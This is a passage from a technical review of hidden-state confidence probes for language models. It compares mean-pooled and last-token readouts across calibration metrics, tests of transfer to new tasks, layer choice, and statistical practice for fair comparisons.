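X holds the N token states, one per row, and the learned matrices L and R each reduce a state to 64 numbers. The method multiplies every pair of these numbers at each token, then averages each pair's products across tokens. The result shows which features occur together at the same token, which a plain mean can't show.

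On an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, covariance pooling ranked the forecasts about as well as attention pooling and was much less overconfident. The chosen covariance probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote in its answers, even though their AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758). Most of the advantage must therefore come from how scores were converted to probabilities. Recalibration might have closed much of the gap between the pooling methods too, but the researchers chose to report raw probabilities.

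Attention pooling may not make probes overconfident on every model. On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, close to the lowest ECE of any probe, which was 0.097 for a probe on the mean hidden state. The forecasting experiments pool over the prompt and the reasoning together, so they don't compare the response mean with the last token.

Even a gap in AUROC between two readouts may not reflect a difference in the information they contain. In an earlier version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which follows probe scores through reasoning traces, average pooling performed near chance. The probe's two class scores were between 1,000 and 10,000 but differed by about 1. The software stored them in bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values are 8 to 16 apart at that size, so rounding erased the difference. With a more precise format, average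 pooling performed well above chance.

### The training loss

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are the usual losses for training a confidence probe. Take a group of answers of which a share q is correct, all with stated probability p. The expected losses are

cross-entropy: −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Expected cross-entropy and Brier loss are both lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability that the answer is correct, so with enough data and a flexible enough probe the two should give the same probabilities. They differ in how strongly they correct individual mistakes. For an answer with label y (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y for cross-entropy and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for Brier. If a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.99, the slopes are 0.99 and 0.02, so cross-entropy training corrects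 the mistake strongly and Brier training hardly corrects it at all. This makes Brier training less sensitive to wrong labels, but also slower to correct an overconfident probe.

In practice, the difference between Brier and cross-entropy loss may be small. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained the same probe with each loss on the steps of reasoning traces. The Brier results stayed within the variation between cross-entropy runs with different random seeds on every measure of calibration and error detection. The probe was a small transformer, so the result may not hold for a linear probe trained on few examples.

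The training target can matter more than the choice between these two losses. CoCal's alternative target gives a correct response the success rate of its question instead of 1. If half the responses to a question are correct, the average target over groups of eight responses is

0.5² + (0.5 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.28

A probe that can identify the question but not the quality of the response would therefore output 0.28 instead of 0.5. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, mean confidence fell from 0.644 with ordinary labels to 0.593 with this target, while accuracy was 0.638. ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.103 on average, but it fell on AIME 2025 because the lower target offset the overconfidence there.

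### The choice of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of n independent answers with confidence p, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 300 answers spread evenly over ten bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance average about 0.06, rising to 0.08 with twenty bins. CoCal's AIME datasets each have 300 responses, ten for each problem, so chance probably accounts for a good part of their ECE. The chance component is smaller when a readout puts most confidences into a few bins. This favours readouts with little information, whose probabilities tend to cluster around the model's overall accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* prefers the Brier score as a single summary for a related reason, which is that a probe that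 performs near chance can easily have a low ECE.

Using fewer bins reduces the part of ECE that comes from chance, but it can hide real errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. CoCal and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* use ten bins of equal width. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses ten for forecasts and fifteen for mathematics, so even ECEs from the same paper aren't always comparable.

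Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. Their linear probes use the last token to estimate whether a model's verdict on other models' answers is right. To calculate the statistic, they sort the verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, with each difference weighted by the confidence itself:

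C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − p_j) p_j, summed over the k least confident verdicts

The statistic is the largest value of this total minus the smallest, including the starting value of 0. A long run of overconfident verdicts lowers the total, and a run of underconfident ones raises it. The weights make errors at high confidence count most.

Kuiper and ECE can disagree about which method is better calibrated. On one set of verdicts by GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did better on Kuiper than a method based on agreement between repeated samples (0.069 versus 0.093), but worse on ECE (0.119 versus 0.098). This ECE gap, which reverses under Kuiper, is about as large as the biggest difference between readouts in CoCal.

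## Which readout holds up on new tasks and models

The last token ranked answers better on mathematics in the CoCal experiments, while the response mean did better on document-based answers in Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison. Neither comparison tested the readouts on a different kind of task, although probes are likely to be used on such tasks.

Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift to test how well probes transfer, and trained more than 2,000 probes with it. In their survey of earlier work on probe robustness, no two papers had used the same combination of datasets to test transfer, and 54 per cent had tried only one kind of distribution shift, which helps explain why the papers' conclusions conflict.

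### The ProbeDrift experiment

The main probe follows Azaria and Mitchell's design. It is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it takes a hidden state from the language model's middle layer. The training target is each answer's AlignScore. Every probe trains on 1,800 examples, and only their source changes. For a test on SciQ, a set of science questions, the five settings are:

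| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| Familiar data | 1,800 examples from SciQ |
| Held-out dataset | 200 from each of nine other datasets, six of them question answering |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries |

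The readout comparison uses three of these settings: familiar data, the held-out dataset and several datasets from another task. It averages results over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions with longer answers.

The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, discarding answers at random gives an average share of correct answers among those kept of 0.60 across all rejection rates. An oracle, which discards wrong answers first, raises that average to 0.6 × (1 − ln 0.6) = 0.91. A PRR of 0.59 then corresponds to an average of 0.78, and a PRR of 0.20 to 0.66.

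PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so ProbeDrift tests ranking, not calibration. Ranking can hold up on a new task while calibration fails, as happened with Xi and colleagues' probe on mathematics.

### The response mean against the last token

Stacey and colleagues compared the two readouts on six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each cell gives the PRR for the response mean, then for the last response token:

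| Model | Familiar data | Held-out dataset | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.11 / −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.28 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.03 / −0.09 |
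| Average | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.08 |

The two readouts perform almost equally on familiar data, and neither has an overall advantage on a held-out dataset. When training uses only a different task, the averaged readout is better on all six models, by 0.01 on Falcon to 0.18 on Gemma, but both readouts lose most of their ranking ability.

Most of these results come from one training run each. Stacey and colleagues repeated the averaged probe on Llama 3.1 8B with five random seeds, and its PRR on the other task averaged 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the single run, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the last-token probe varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the lead of 0.14 on Llama could be partly due to chance. Over six models, the standard deviation of the average lead falls to about 0.03, so chance is unlikely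 to explain the full 0.12. But the six results share the same datasets, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks.

Larger training sets gave similarly erratic results. With the averaged readout on Llama, PRR on the other task was 0.30 with 1,800 examples, 0.17 with twice as many and 0.32 with four times as many.

The lead also depends on the method for grading answers. On Llama, it was 0.14 with AlignScore and 0.18 with a language model as the judge, but only 0.03 with ROUGE-L.

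### Short answers and long ones

Answers average 1.5 words in SciQ and 2.3 in TriviaQA, so the mean usually covers only a few hidden states. For a one-token answer, the mean and the last state are the same vector. Both probes then get the same input at test time, so any difference between them must come from training.

In the other-task setting, the probes for these questions train on summaries, which average 21 words in XSum, one of the three training sets, and 54 in CNN/DailyMail. A summary normally ends with a full stop, so the last-token probe trains mostly on states at full stops but is tested on states at words such as "Canberra". The averaged probe trains on vectors made up mostly of states at words, so its training data is probably more like its test input.

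Two other results fit this explanation. On Llama and Gemma, a probe trained on a random response token had a PRR of 0.20 on the other task, compared with 0.09 for the last token, although it was much worse on familiar data. And the mean has no overall lead in the held-out setting, where the training data include other short answers. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* offers a related reason for poor last-token results: end-of-sequence noise often degrades the last state.

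This explanation works only if the stored answers end at a word rather than a closing marker. If it is right, a probe should be trained on the kinds of tokens it will be used on, and averaging is one way to do this.

The averaged probe also has a mismatch between its training data, which are means over dozens of tokens, and the new inputs, which are means over two or three. The earlier calculation on answer length suggests that this could make the probe overconfident, which PRR would not detect.

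None of the readouts transferred on PubmedQA, whose answers average 37 words. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the response mean had a PRR of 0.39 on familiar data, but every readout tested was between −0.12 and 0.01 under both shifts. The response mean's lead on the other task (0.25 against 0.09 on these two models) therefore comes almost entirely from SciQ and TriviaQA, where the corresponding figures are about 0.37 and 0.14.

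Probes fitted to each dataset separately still work, so the hidden states on PubmedQA contain information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the states and correctness differs between datasets. They checked this by compressing Llama's states to two dimensions chosen to predict AlignScore. When they trained on summaries instead of familiar data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on SciQ and from 0.35 to −0.09 on PubmedQA.

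Poor labels also explain part of the failure on long answers. In a small check of 50 answer pairs per dataset, AlignScore agreed well with human preferences on SciQ and TriviaQA (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but poorly on XSum (0.32). The language-model judge scored 0.52 on XSum.

When the judge supplied both the training labels and the test grades, Llama's averaged probe transferred much better on PubmedQA. Its PRR was 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 in the held-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. The same probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13 when graded with AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues ran this experiment only with the averaged readout, so it is still unclear which readout transfers better on long answers with good labels.

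### Which tokens to average

On Llama and Gemma, Stacey and colleagues also tested readouts that use the context, meaning the tokens before the response. The figures are average PRR:

| Readout | Familiar data | Held-out dataset | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of response tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Random response token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
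| Mean of all tokens | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mean of context tokens | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Last context token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Adding the context to the average lowers PRR on familiar data from 0.58 to 0.33. A three-token answer after a 60-token prompt makes up less than 5 per cent of such an average. The rest varies with the prompt and adds noise to the probe's input.

The context contains useful information, since its last token alone reaches 0.46. Averaging the hidden states across the context halves that figure. Under causal attention, states near the start of a prompt cannot depend on the whole question, so most of the averaged states lack some of the information needed to judge how hard the question is.

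Changing the task makes the problem worse. When a probe is trained on summarisation and tested on trivia, the context changes from a whole article or dialogue to a question, and an average over all tokens mostly reflects that difference.

Which readout performs better can depend on which tokens are averaged. On familiar data, the last response token beats the mean over all tokens by 0.24 but only matches the mean over the response. Yocam and colleagues found that the last token beat an average that probably included the question, so their result is compatible with ProbeDrift.

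The one exception is when the language-model judge graded Llama's answers, where the mean of all tokens reached 0.36 on the other task and the response mean reached 0.35. In the held-out setting, the response mean was still far ahead, at 0.51 against 0.19.

### Layer choice

The layer affects transfer at least as much as the readout does. These are PRRs for the response mean, averaged over the same six models:

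| Layer | Familiar data | Held-out dataset | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 below the middle | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 above the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Moving from the middle layer to the last lowers the score by only 0.04 on familiar data but by 0.15 on the other task, slightly more than the 0.12 lost by switching from the mean to the last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score on the other task falls from 0.30 to −0.10. The last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, and the tokens that typically come next in a news summary differ from those that follow a two-word answer.

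Comparisons that change both the layer and the readout can therefore be misleading. The mean at the last layer (0.05) transfers slightly worse than the last token at the middle layer (0.08), but the mean transfers better when both are taken from the middle layer.

The middle layer doesn't suit every model either. On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the averaged probe scored 0.03 on the other task at the middle layer and 0.20 eight layers higher. Stacey and colleagues compared the readouts at the middle layer and varied the layer only for the averaged probe, so the last-token readout may transfer better at a layer they did not test.

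The type of probe mattered less, except that a linear probe fitted in a single step by least squares scored only 0.05 on the other task when it used the response mean from the middle layer. With the same input, a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26 and the neural network scored 0.25.

### Token probabilities

A much simpler confidence measure ranks short answers better than these probes under most shifts. Sequence probability is the probability the model gave to its whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. It needs no training, so a change of training data cannot affect it. The table compares it with the averaged middle-layer probe, using three datasets with short answers and three with long ones:

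| PRR | Llama, short | Gemma, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, familiar data | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Probe, held-out dataset | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Probe, one dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Probe, several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Probe, one dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

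On short answers, sequence probability beats the response-mean probe in every shifted setting, and on Gemma it does so even on familiar data. It also beats the last token. Its PRR averages about 0.41 across SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA on both models. The response mean reached 0.29 on a held-out dataset and 0.25 on the other task, while the last token reached 0.31 and 0.09, respectively.

On long answers, sequence probability is no better than chance. There are many ways to write a correct 50-word summary, and the probability of any one of them depends heavily on its length and wording. With a two-word answer, the probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to give that answer rather than a different one.

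However, correcting for length can make a confidence score worse. Perplexity, which uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total, had a PRR of 0.20 on Llama's SciQ answers, compared with 0.58 for sequence probability.

Stacey and colleagues combine the two signals in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training states, allowing for how much those states vary in each direction. R is the rank of that distance among the training distances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight on sequence probability is

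weight = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The averaged probe gets the remaining weight. For example, the score for an answer with R = 0.3 is weighted 80 per cent to sequence probability and 20 per cent to the probe. The method first converts both scores to ranks within the test set, so it can't score a single answer without the rest of the set.

On short answers with Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 on a held-out dataset, better than either signal alone. In the three settings with larger shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. On long answers, the combination lowered PRR on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and to 0.03 on Gemma.

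### Other transfer tests

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested linear probes on seven datasets in three formats: short-answer questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The models had to give only the final answer, so the responses were again short. Average AUROCs for Qwen3 8B were:

| Readout | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Mean state | 0.797 | 0.640 |
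| Last token | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

As in ProbeDrift, the mean outperforms the last token more clearly when the type of task changes. But Srey and colleagues average over all layers as well as all response tokens, while their last-token readout uses only the final layer. ProbeDrift's layer results suggest that the difference in layers alone could produce a gap of 0.037.

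Internal variance transferred best to new formats. It gives the probe three numbers instead of the hidden states. Two measure how much the averaged states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the model's predictions. With so few inputs, the probe is less able to overfit to one format.

On familiar data, the mean gave better ranking but slightly worse calibration than the last token. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 0.828 against 0.819 for the last token, and its ECE was 0.227 against 0.216.

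Srey and colleagues also applied last-token probes to individual claims in long texts. A probe trained on 256 biography claims had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets, including books, cities and films. The entropy of the model's predictions, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.682 on those eight sets. Token probabilities can therefore still be useful for long texts if one scores each claim separately.

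Averaging hidden states over the response does not guarantee that a probe will transfer, even between similar datasets. In *Confidently Wrong*, probes on the response mean lost about 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when moved between two sets of financial questions, on all three model families. After the move, they typically scored below confidence measures taken from the model's output.

There is little evidence from larger models, and it mostly concerns targets other than confidence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS to predict, partway through the reasoning, which answer the model would finally give. Linear probes on single tokens were near chance at every layer and position, but attention probes succeeded. The attention probes were trained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Further training on 20 questions barely changed their overall accuracy across tests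 that included the harder GPQA Diamond questions.

The result is evidence against reading an arbitrary position in a long reasoning trace. However, it doesn't test the end of a finished response, and it involves predicting the answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

When a response includes reasoning, the average can cover the whole trace or only the answer. Srey and colleagues tried both with Gemma 3 12B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. Averaging over only the answer tokens improved some of the hidden-state readouts but made several probability-based measures much worse.

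## How to compare the two readouts fairly

Most published comparisons changed something else along with the readout, such as the layer or the tokens in the average. Even when only the readout changes, a result on one task may not hold on another. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems that call external libraries, accuracy across four models was 71 to 77 per cent with the response mean and 48 to 54 per cent with the last token. On HumanEval, which has 164 self-contained problems, the last token did better, at 65 to 75 per cent against 50 to 64 per cent for the response mean.

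The reversal persisted when both tests used the same training data. With OpenCoder 8B and a third set of problems for training, the mean scored higher than the last token on BigCodeBench (41 per cent against 19) but lower on HumanEval (47 against 71). Across both benchmarks, the choice of readout alone explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in accuracy, because its opposite effects cancelled out. Choosing a readout for a particular model and task therefore requires comparing the two on that model and task.

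### Fix the answers, labels and prompt

The model should write the responses once, and both probes should use the same responses and grades. If each readout has its own sample, the measured difference between them partly reflects which questions each sample happened to include. This mistake is easy to spot because the model's accuracy on the questions differs between the two readouts.

The text before the answer must also stay fixed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the confidence that models state in words with the probability of their answer tokens. They measured the token probability after two different texts, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its label the same. Over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of the token probability averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing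 the text shifted the gap between the two measures by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap after the bare question (0.145).

Hidden states also depend on the text before the answer, so a researcher who stores answers and later runs them through the model again must restore the original prompt, including the system message and chat formatting.

The prompt can greatly affect this comparison. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on BigCodeBench, the mean had a large lead when the prompt contained only the task and the program. That lead disappeared when the prompt asked the model to consider correctness and ended in "The amount of correctness in the code is", with the last token reaching 63 to 69 per cent and the mean 65 to 67.

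### Save both readouts in one pass

Once the answers are complete, the researcher runs each prompt and answer through the model and saves two vectors per layer, the state at the last response token and the mean over the response tokens. The software can update the mean token by token:

m_t = m_{t−1} + (h_t − m_{t−1}) / t

A separate pass is safer than collecting the states during generation. The model produces each token from the state at the token before it, so the first collected state belongs to the end of the prompt, and averaging all the collected states would include this prompt token. The last collected state belongs to the token before the end-of-sequence token if the answer ended normally, but to the second-last response token if a length limit cut the answer off.

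Rounding in the 16-bit format bfloat16 can also distort the mean. The format cannot represent 257, so if one dimension of the hidden state equals 1 at every token, a running sum in bfloat16 stops at 256, and the mean over a 400-token answer comes out as 0.64 instead of 1. This error affects only the averaged readout on long answers, so it could be mistaken for evidence that averaging fails on them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses 16-bit model weights but 32-bit features, which is sensible for computing the mean.

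Other mistakes come from reading the wrong tokens:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The mean includes padding | An answer's score changes when it shares a batch with longer answers |
| The mean includes the prompt | Different answers to the same question have almost the same mean |
| The mean includes formatting markers | The number of averaged tokens exceeds the length of the answer |
| The "last token" is the end-of-sequence token | The last token is identical in every completed answer |
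| The "last token" is a marker in some answers and a word in others | The probe can tell completed answers from cut-off ones |

Including the wrong tokens in the average can have a large effect. If the software pads a seven-token answer to 40 tokens and averages all 40 states, 33 of them are padding. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, including the prompt made probes trained on averaged states much worse. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) removed formatting markers, which made up 53 per cent of the tokens in one of their training sets, because the markers diluted the mean.

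A probe on the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context, helps check whether the last token is the intended one. The vector there depends only on the token itself, so if every text ends in the same token, the vectors are identical and AUROC must be exactly 0.5. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports this value for the last token on all its models. A researcher who wanted the state at a word such as "Sydney" but gets exactly 0.5 is probably reading the state at a closing marker or a full stop instead.

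The end-of-sequence token and the last word of the answer give different readouts. Using the end-of-sequence token is not wrong in itself, and CoCal did so deliberately, but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* warns of noise at the end of generation. When it is unclear which token a system will use, saving the hidden states for both takes little extra effort.

### Split by question

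The comparison needs separate data for training, choosing settings, recalibration and the final test. All answers to the same question should go into the same one of these four sets. Otherwise, a probe's score for a new answer can reflect how often the model got that question right in the training data, regardless of whether the new answer is correct.

If texts from the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the leak shows up as a drop in AUROC when the researcher splits the data again by question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* ran this check on 1,400 arithmetic texts built from 500 problems, and its probes still detected the errors. A leak may help the averaged hidden state more than the final token's, since the average easily picks up a question's topic.

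### Tune each readout separately

Each readout should get its own layer and regularization strength, chosen from the same list of candidates. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with an averaged probe and used it for their last-token probes too. They tested probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama 3.1 8B. On new high-stakes conversations, logistic regression on the mean had an AUROC of 0.774, while neither last-token probe exceeded 0.687. Some of that lead could come from the choice of layer.

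The choice of layer is less of a concern for their sycophancy result, because the last token outperformed the mean at a layer chosen for the mean. However, the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, which gave the last token an advantage.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses the final layer for every token position. Using a fixed layer isolates the effect of position at that layer, but it doesn't show which readout is better when each uses its best layer. Plotting validation AUROC by layer shows whether the two readouts peak at different depths, in which case a shared layer favours one of them.

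Choosing the layer on the test data makes the results look too good. Ribeiro and colleagues report accuracy both for the layer chosen on validation data and for the layer that did best on the test. Averaged over models, prompts and readouts, accuracy was higher for the layer that did best on the test, by 4.9 points on BigCodeBench (61.6 against 56.7 per cent) and by 8.9 points on HumanEval (61.7 against 52.8). Many published gaps between readouts are smaller than that.

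Regularization should be tuned separately for each readout because averaged states vary less than single ones. In the earlier example with 40 tokens and a noise correlation of 0.1, the mean had about 0.35 times the spread of a single token's state. A probe on the mean needs weights 2.9 times as large to produce the same spread of scores, which makes the penalty on squared weights about eight times as high. With a shared penalty, the averaged probe might do worse because the penalty keeps its weights too small. Scaling each dimension to the same spread, separately for each readout, removes most of this problem, but the best penalty may still differ between the two.

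### Recalibrate, then test once

Both probes are then recalibrated with the same method, such as Platt scaling, fitted on the same held-out answers. If only one is recalibrated, the difference in ECE mostly reflects the recalibration. A large change in ECE with no change in AUROC is a sign of this.

The final test should include familiar data, a related dataset and a different task, as in ProbeDrift. The layer, regularization and recalibration should stay fixed, because someone who uses the probe on a new task may have no labels to tune it with.

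Retuning a probe on the new data can make it look much more robust than it is. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained on programs with a single planted bug and tested on BigCodeBench's ordinary wrong answers. Accuracy was 19.6 per cent when they chose the layer using the planted bugs and 32.9 per cent when they chose it using a separate part of BigCodeBench.

Stacey and colleagues also recommend a baseline that uses token probabilities. If this baseline beats both probes, the choice of readout matters little. Their full set of experiments took over 10,000 GPU hours, so they provide a smaller version of the test suite.

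### How many answers are enough?

Suppose both readouts have an AUROC of about 0.90 on 150 correct and 150 wrong answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982) give an approximate variance for one AUROC, A, with n answers of each kind:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random correct answers both score higher than a random wrong answer, and Q₂ approximates the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.018 here.

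The two estimates come from the same answers, so they tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is

0.018 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.014

A gap of 0.03 is then about two standard errors, just enough to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.026 and the same gap would not be significant.

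Even with pairing, 300 answers are rather few for a gap of this size. If the true difference is 0.03, the test would detect it only a little more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 270 answers of each kind. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 that often would take about 2,400 of each kind.

### Ten answers to the same problem

The calculation assumes 300 independent answers, such as one to each of 300 problems. Ten answers to each of 30 problems carry less information, because answers to the same problem share its topic and difficulty, and the model may make the same mistake all ten times. Sampling more answers per problem gives a more precise estimate of how the readouts do on those 30 problems, but little evidence of how they would do on others.

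A standard approximation for m answers per problem is

effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where c is the correlation between answers to the same problem, here in how much each one contributes to the difference between the readouts. For 300 answers with m = 10:

| Correlation c | Effective number of answers | Standard error of the difference | Gap of 0.03, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
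| 0 | 300 | 0.014 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 0.024 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.034 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.045 | 0.7 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 makes the gap inconclusive.

The bootstrap accounts for both the pairing and the repeated answers without estimating these correlations. The researcher randomly draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes all the answers to each drawn question. The researcher then calculates the difference between the two AUROCs on this sample and repeats the procedure at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form a confidence interval. Drawing individual answers instead of questions would usually make the interval too narrow.

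The interval accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs, which was considerable in ProbeDrift. The researcher should therefore also repeat the training with different random seeds and training samples.

### An example with paired intervals

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used this kind of test in an appendix to compare the last token's hidden state with the mean across tokens. Its concepts are the truthfulness of given answers and the sentiment of reviews, so the results don't directly concern a model's confidence in its own answers. The researchers averaged over only the answer tokens for truthfulness and over the whole review for sentiment, excluding special tokens.

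They tuned the strength of regularization for each readout on one held-out set, compared the readouts on a second, and drew whole questions or reviews for the bootstrap. A positive difference means that the mean had the higher AUROC:

| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean minus last token | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.026 to −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.015 to +0.001 |
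| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.023 to −0.005 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.001 to +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | +0.003 to +0.029 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.019 |

Two of the sentiment intervals lie entirely above zero, but none of the three gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers ran 18 comparisons, including some with other readouts. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among 18 tests at the 5 per cent level would be 60 per cent.

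They used Holm's method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/18 = 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. The truthfulness losses on Llama and Gemma passed. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, a two-sided p-value typically changes in steps of 0.002, which is large relative to the 0.0028 threshold, so 10,000 samples would be better for this many tests.

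The comparison is somewhat uneven because both readouts used the same layer in each model, at a depth the researchers fixed in advance and later checked only with last-token probes. The mean may work better at a different layer, and with differences this small, a slight improvement could change the result.

### Report results by answer length

Two readouts can tie overall even when one does better on short answers and the other on long ones. The researcher should therefore also report AUROC and calibration within bands of answer length. This prevents a probe from scoring well just by detecting length, since long answers are wrong more often.

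Each band has fewer answers, though. Splitting the 300 independent answers into four equal bands doubles the standard error of the difference within each band to about 0.029, so a gap would have to be nearly 0.06 to be distinguishable from noise. A small test set may support only two bands, and every extra comparison adds to the correction for multiple tests.

Stacey and colleagues point out that length, subject and difficulty often change together between datasets. A researcher can separate length from the other two by asking the same questions twice, once for a short answer and once for an explanation. If the position of each mistake is known, grouping the answers by how far the mistake is from the end tests the main argument for the final token more directly.

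### Storage and timing

Storage is hardly a reason to prefer one readout. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, saving the last state in 16 bits and the mean in 32 bits at every layer takes about 0.8 megabytes per answer, or 1.6 gigabytes for 2,000 answers. Answer length doesn't change these figures, because there is no need to store every token's state.

The finished probes are also small. Bajwa and Poesio's saved files take about half a megabyte per behaviour, including five probes and several steering directions. A linear probe on the averaged hidden state needs only a running total of token scores and a token count. Scoring a token takes about 8,000 operations, while the model uses roughly 16 billion to process it.

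The more important practical difference is when the score becomes available:

| Readout | When the score is available | Extra model steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Before the answer begins | None |
| Response mean | Provisionally during the answer, finally at its end | One if a length limit cuts the answer off |
| Last response token | At the end of the answer | One if a length limit cuts the answer off |
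| End-of-sequence token | Just after the end | One |

An extra step processes one token, so it adds about 2.5 per cent to the generation time of a 40-token answer and 0.25 per cent to that of a 400-token answer.

Averaging the hidden states generated so far could let a system stop a bad 400-token answer after 100 tokens. But a probe trained on complete answers may be badly calibrated on partial ones, because a mean over fewer tokens is noisier. A last-token probe has a similar problem mid-answer because it was trained on final tokens. For early stopping, researchers should train and test either readout on answers cut off at the points where the system will use the score.
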